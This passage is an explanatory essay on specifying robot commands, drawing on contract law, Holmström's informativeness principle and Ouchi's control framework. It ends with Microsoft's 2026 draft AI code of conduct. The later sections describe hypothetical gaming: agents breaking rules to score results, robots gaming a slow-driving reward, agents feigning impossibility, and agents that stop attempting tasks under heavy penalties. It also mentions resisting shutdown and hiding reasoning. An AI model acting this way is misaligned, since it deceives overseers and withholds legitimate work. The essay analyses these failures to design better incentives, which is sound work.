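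A robot told to follow a particular route should still report any problem it can see. Spearin's contract required him to check the plans and report discrepancies, but the Court held that he didn't have to investigate the history of the sewers. Similarly, a robot that sees the cable should report it before driving into it, but it doesn't have to look behind every curtain for hidden problems.

### When evidence about conduct is worth using

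An employer who pays by results may wonder whether to watch the work as well. Bengt Holmström gave a precise answer in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). In his model, an agent chooses an action a, such as how much effort to make. The employer can't observe a, but sees a result x that depends on both a and luck. The employer may also see a signal y, such as a supervisor's report. The signal is uninformative if the joint probability of x and y can be split into two factors:

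f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

The action appears only in h, which doesn't contain y, so once the employer knows the result, the signal adds no information about what the agent did. Holmström proved that a signal can make both sides better off if and only if this equation fails. A contract can make some use of any informative signal that costs nothing, however noisy it is.

In an invented example, a courier carrying a vase is either careful or careless. The vase arrives intact on 90 per cent of careful trips and 60 per cent of careless ones. The van's log shows slow driving on 80 per cent of careful trips and 30 per cent of careless ones, whether or not the vase breaks. In the table, a ratio above 1 is evidence that the courier was careful.

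| What the employer sees | Probability if careful | Probability if careless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact vase, no log | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Intact vase, slow driving | 0.72 | 0.18 | 4.0 |
| Intact vase, fast driving | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Broken vase, no log | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Broken vase, slow driving | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Broken vase, fast driving | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The log is informative because it changes the ratio for each result. An intact vase normally counts in the courier's favor, but it counts against them if the log shows that they drove fast.

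An employer who can see the vase learns nothing more about the courier from a customer's complaint if the chance of a complaint depends only on whether the vase broke. Suppose customers complain about 70 per cent of broken vases and 5 per cent of intact ones, however the courier behaved. The probability of an intact vase and a complaint is then 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 for a careful courier and 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 for a careless one. The ratio is 1.5, the same as for an intact vase alone (0.90 / 0.60).

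In Holmström's example, a repairman's machine can break down because of a part he maintains or a part he doesn't. If the employer can tell which part failed, the best contract pays him more when the fault was outside his control.

His theorem doesn't establish how much a signal is worth, and watching people costs money. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) explains that it is hard to weigh a signal's value against its cost because economists typically can't solve for the best contract, so they can't see how it would change with better evidence. The original proof also relied on a mathematical shortcut that is not always valid, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition that works without it.

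To save money, Holmström suggested examining conduct either only after a bad result or only at random. The first method would never detect the push in execution 6, because the robot ended up at the chair. Random checks would detect some pushes. If people push a robot in one run out of twenty, examining ten random logs gives a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one push.

### What can be measured and what people understand

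Whether a customer should dictate the method also depends on whether anyone knows a method that works. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) combines this question with whether the organisation can measure the result. The table gives the paper's four examples, each with an invented command for a robot.

| | People understand the method | People don't understand the method |
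|---|---|---|
| They can measure the result | Control either one (Apollo Moon programme; "Go to the chair") | Control the result (fashion boutique; "Fold the shirt") |
| They can't measure the result | Control behaviour (tin-can factory; "Sterilise the forceps") | Control neither directly (research laboratory; "Keep Grandfather company") |

It makes sense to demand a result when the result is easy to check but the method is hard to specify. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a shop can count sales and leftover stock. Programmers similarly struggle to write down how to fold any shirt, though anyone can see whether a shirt is folded. Sterilizing forceps calls for demanding a way of working instead. Bacteria are invisible, but hospitals know what temperature and how many minutes will kill them, so a record of the temperature and time is better evidence than a look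 at the forceps.

The tin-can factory is a strange choice for its place in the table, because tin cans are easy to inspect. Ouchi argued that if every machine and worker follows the right steps, the manager knows the cans are good without inspecting them, even though inspection is possible.

Apollo engineers could specify every step and could also see whether the capsule came back. Ouchi says an organisation that can check either the process or the result will prefer whichever control is cheaper. But even one failed mission would have been too great a loss, so hundreds of ground controllers monitored the process. Checking the result comes too late when the first failure is unacceptable, so a home robot also needs limits on how hard it may bump into a child.

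For the laboratory, Ouchi described "clan" control, in which the organisation selects people who already share its values or teaches its values to those who don't. The nearest equivalent for a robot is to train it on general principles and hope that it applies them where nobody can check.

Ouchi thought that judging results usually takes less administration than supervising work. He compared two departments of one company. In purchasing, 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year by comparing suppliers' bids, without inspecting how the suppliers worked. The warehouses employed about 1,400 people, and foremen supervised them. But storing and packing goods takes many people however they are managed. Purchasing had 3 managers (14 per cent of its staff) and the warehouses had about 150 (11 per cent), so the figures don't show that supervised work needed more managers per worker.

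The two controls also don't simply replace each other, as Ouchi and Maguire (1975) concluded in *Organizational Control* from a study of employees at five levels of a hierarchy.

### A robot needs no wage

Holmström's argument depends on people's dislike of risk. A courier whose pay depends only on the vase will sometimes lose money through bad luck, and a courier who dislikes risk wants higher pay in return. An employer with evidence of the courier's conduct can reward care while exposing the courier to less of this risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain if the agent is indifferent to risk. A robot needs no compensation for bad luck, so this reason for monitoring doesn't apply to it.

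Training provides a different reason to demand a way of working. A robot that learns from results alone will eventually learn to be careful with the vase, because careful driving earns a reward 90 per cent of the time and careless driving 60 per cent. But it will learn slowly, because luck also affects the results. If a courier is careful, an observer who starts with even odds and sees only the vases needs about 20 deliveries, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the courier is careful. An observer who also sees the log needs about 6.

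Rewarding a way of working is risky because training favours whatever the check rewards. Suppose the designer gives 1 point for an intact vase and w points for slow driving. A careful robot averages 0.9 + 0.8w points. Another robot always drives slowly but never straps the vase down, so it delivers only 60 per cent of vases intact and averages 0.6 + w. If w is above 1.5, the second robot scores higher, and slow driving is no longer good evidence of care.

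People also respond to incentives this way. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes the move from narrow models of pay for performance to models of employees with several tasks. His work with Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for the tasks an employer can measure draw effort away from the rest. A human courier might still strap the vase down out of habit or pride, but a robot will do so only if something in its design or training favours it.

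Ouchi warned that obvious monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy and leaves them merely compliant. Reading a robot's motor log carries no such risk, but judging each step still takes a lot of work, as it did for the computer tasks.

### "Go to the chair" written out

These comparisons suggest that whoever gives the command should demand the result and leave the method open, unless they can't check the result, can't risk a first failure, or have a reason for restricting the method that the result won't show. Whoever adds a restriction is then responsible for its consequences.

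For the person on the sofa and the wooden chair, a full specification could have five parts:

1. Goal condition: when the robot stops, it is within one metre of the wooden chair by the window, and it stays there until the next command. The condition refers to the chair, not to the spot where it stood.
2. Stated limits: none, because the speaker gave none. If the speaker had added "but keep off the rug", this part would read ¬rug U (chair ∧ ¬rug), and the limit would end on arrival.
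3. Unspoken conditions: on every trip, the robot touches no person or animal, knocks nothing over and slows down near people. It infers others from the scene, such as keeping a drink level or passing a sleeping person quietly. If no route meets all of them, it asks before setting off.
4. Test that the robot did it: the robot set off in response to this command, and its motors account for the distance it travelled. If it asked for a push and got one, the record says "completed with help".
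5. Report on failure: the robot tells the speaker which part failed, where it is, what it has moved or damaged and what would allow it to finish.

The owner should be able to change the one-metre limit to suit the errand. Parts 1 and 3 get separate verdicts, so execution 3, in which the robot knocks over the lamp, passes part 1 and fails part 3.

Part 4 compares two logs. In execution 6, the robot's position log would show about twice the distance that its motors drove, which reveals the push. The comparison needs a tolerance for small skids. Before selling the robot, the maker has to test whether it responds to commands at all, by moving the chair and varying the command.

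The report in part 5 should draw on the sensors and logs rather than on a model's own account. For execution 6, the speaker would learn from it that a motor failed 2.5 metres from the window, that the robot touched nothing and that a person pushed it the rest of the way.

The speaker is responsible for the limits they state, and the robot's maker is responsible for the fixed safety conditions and for how the robot interprets the rest of the command.

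### The same command in an empty warehouse

Now the robot is in a locked warehouse with a bare, level floor, one chair and nobody inside. Most of part 3 is unnecessary because there is nobody to hit or wake and nothing to knock over. The robot only has to avoid damaging itself, the chair and the walls. Part 2 is empty unless the owner wants to protect some area of the floor.

Part 4 can be dropped too, by Holmström's condition. In the living room, a robot could reach the chair by driving or by being pushed, so the motor log adds information that the final position doesn't give. In the warehouse, nobody can push the robot or carry the chair, and the floor doesn't slope, so a robot at the chair must have driven there and the motor log adds nothing on that question. The owner may still want the log for another purpose, such as finding out why a wheel is wearing down.

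The goal condition and the report on failure have to stay. The report matters more here than in the living room because nobody is around to notice a stalled robot.

All of this depends on the warehouse being empty. The shortened specification doesn't protect a night watchman who comes in, so the robot needs one extra rule, to stop if it detects a person. Without that rule, the owner has to guarantee that nobody will enter and is responsible if that assumption turns out to be false, as the government was when it drew the plans for the sewer in Brooklyn.

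### Failing a task rather than working around the rules

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) for its models and invited public comment. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). According to Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026), the draft forbids models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. THE Journal reported the same month that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

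This would put the limits above the goal condition in the five-part specification. If the only way to the chair crosses the forbidden rug, the robot stops and reports the conflict. It hasn't satisfied the command, but it has behaved as it should. Spearin did much the same when he stopped work, told the government why and waited for an answer.

A large enough reward for reaching the chair can outweigh a side-effect penalty, but no reward can outweigh a strict ranking.

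A developer who wants an agent to follow the rules and report the tasks it can't finish has to grade for that. Suppose the rules block 10 of 100 tasks. A compliant agent finishes 90 and reports the other 10, while a second agent finishes all 100 by breaking a rule in 10 of them.

| Scoring method | Compliant agent | Agent that works around the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each result | 90 | 100 |
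| 1 point for each result with no rule broken | 90 | 90 |
| The same, minus 1 point for each broken rule | 90 | 80 |

Scoring only results trains the agent to break the rules. The second method, which resembles completion under policy, favours neither agent, and only the third favours the compliant one. A developer could instead give points for honestly reporting failure, but unless somebody checked that each task was impossible, an agent could earn them by giving up on tasks it could have finished.

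Large penalties can also make an agent avoid attempting tasks. Suppose an attempt earns a point 90 per cent of the time and accidentally breaks a rule 5 per cent of the time. If each broken rule loses k points, an attempt is worth 0.9 − 0.05k on average, so when k is above 18 the agent scores better by never trying. A strict ranking that covers accidents has the same problem to an extreme degree. A home robot can never be certain that it won't hit the lamp, so it would never move. The rule in Microsoft's draft is easier to defend as a ban on deliberate workarounds, with accidents left to ordinary limits on force and speed.

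It is still unknown whether such a rule changes what models do. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the company published it, and that it intends a revised version to guide the models it develops in 2027 and later.
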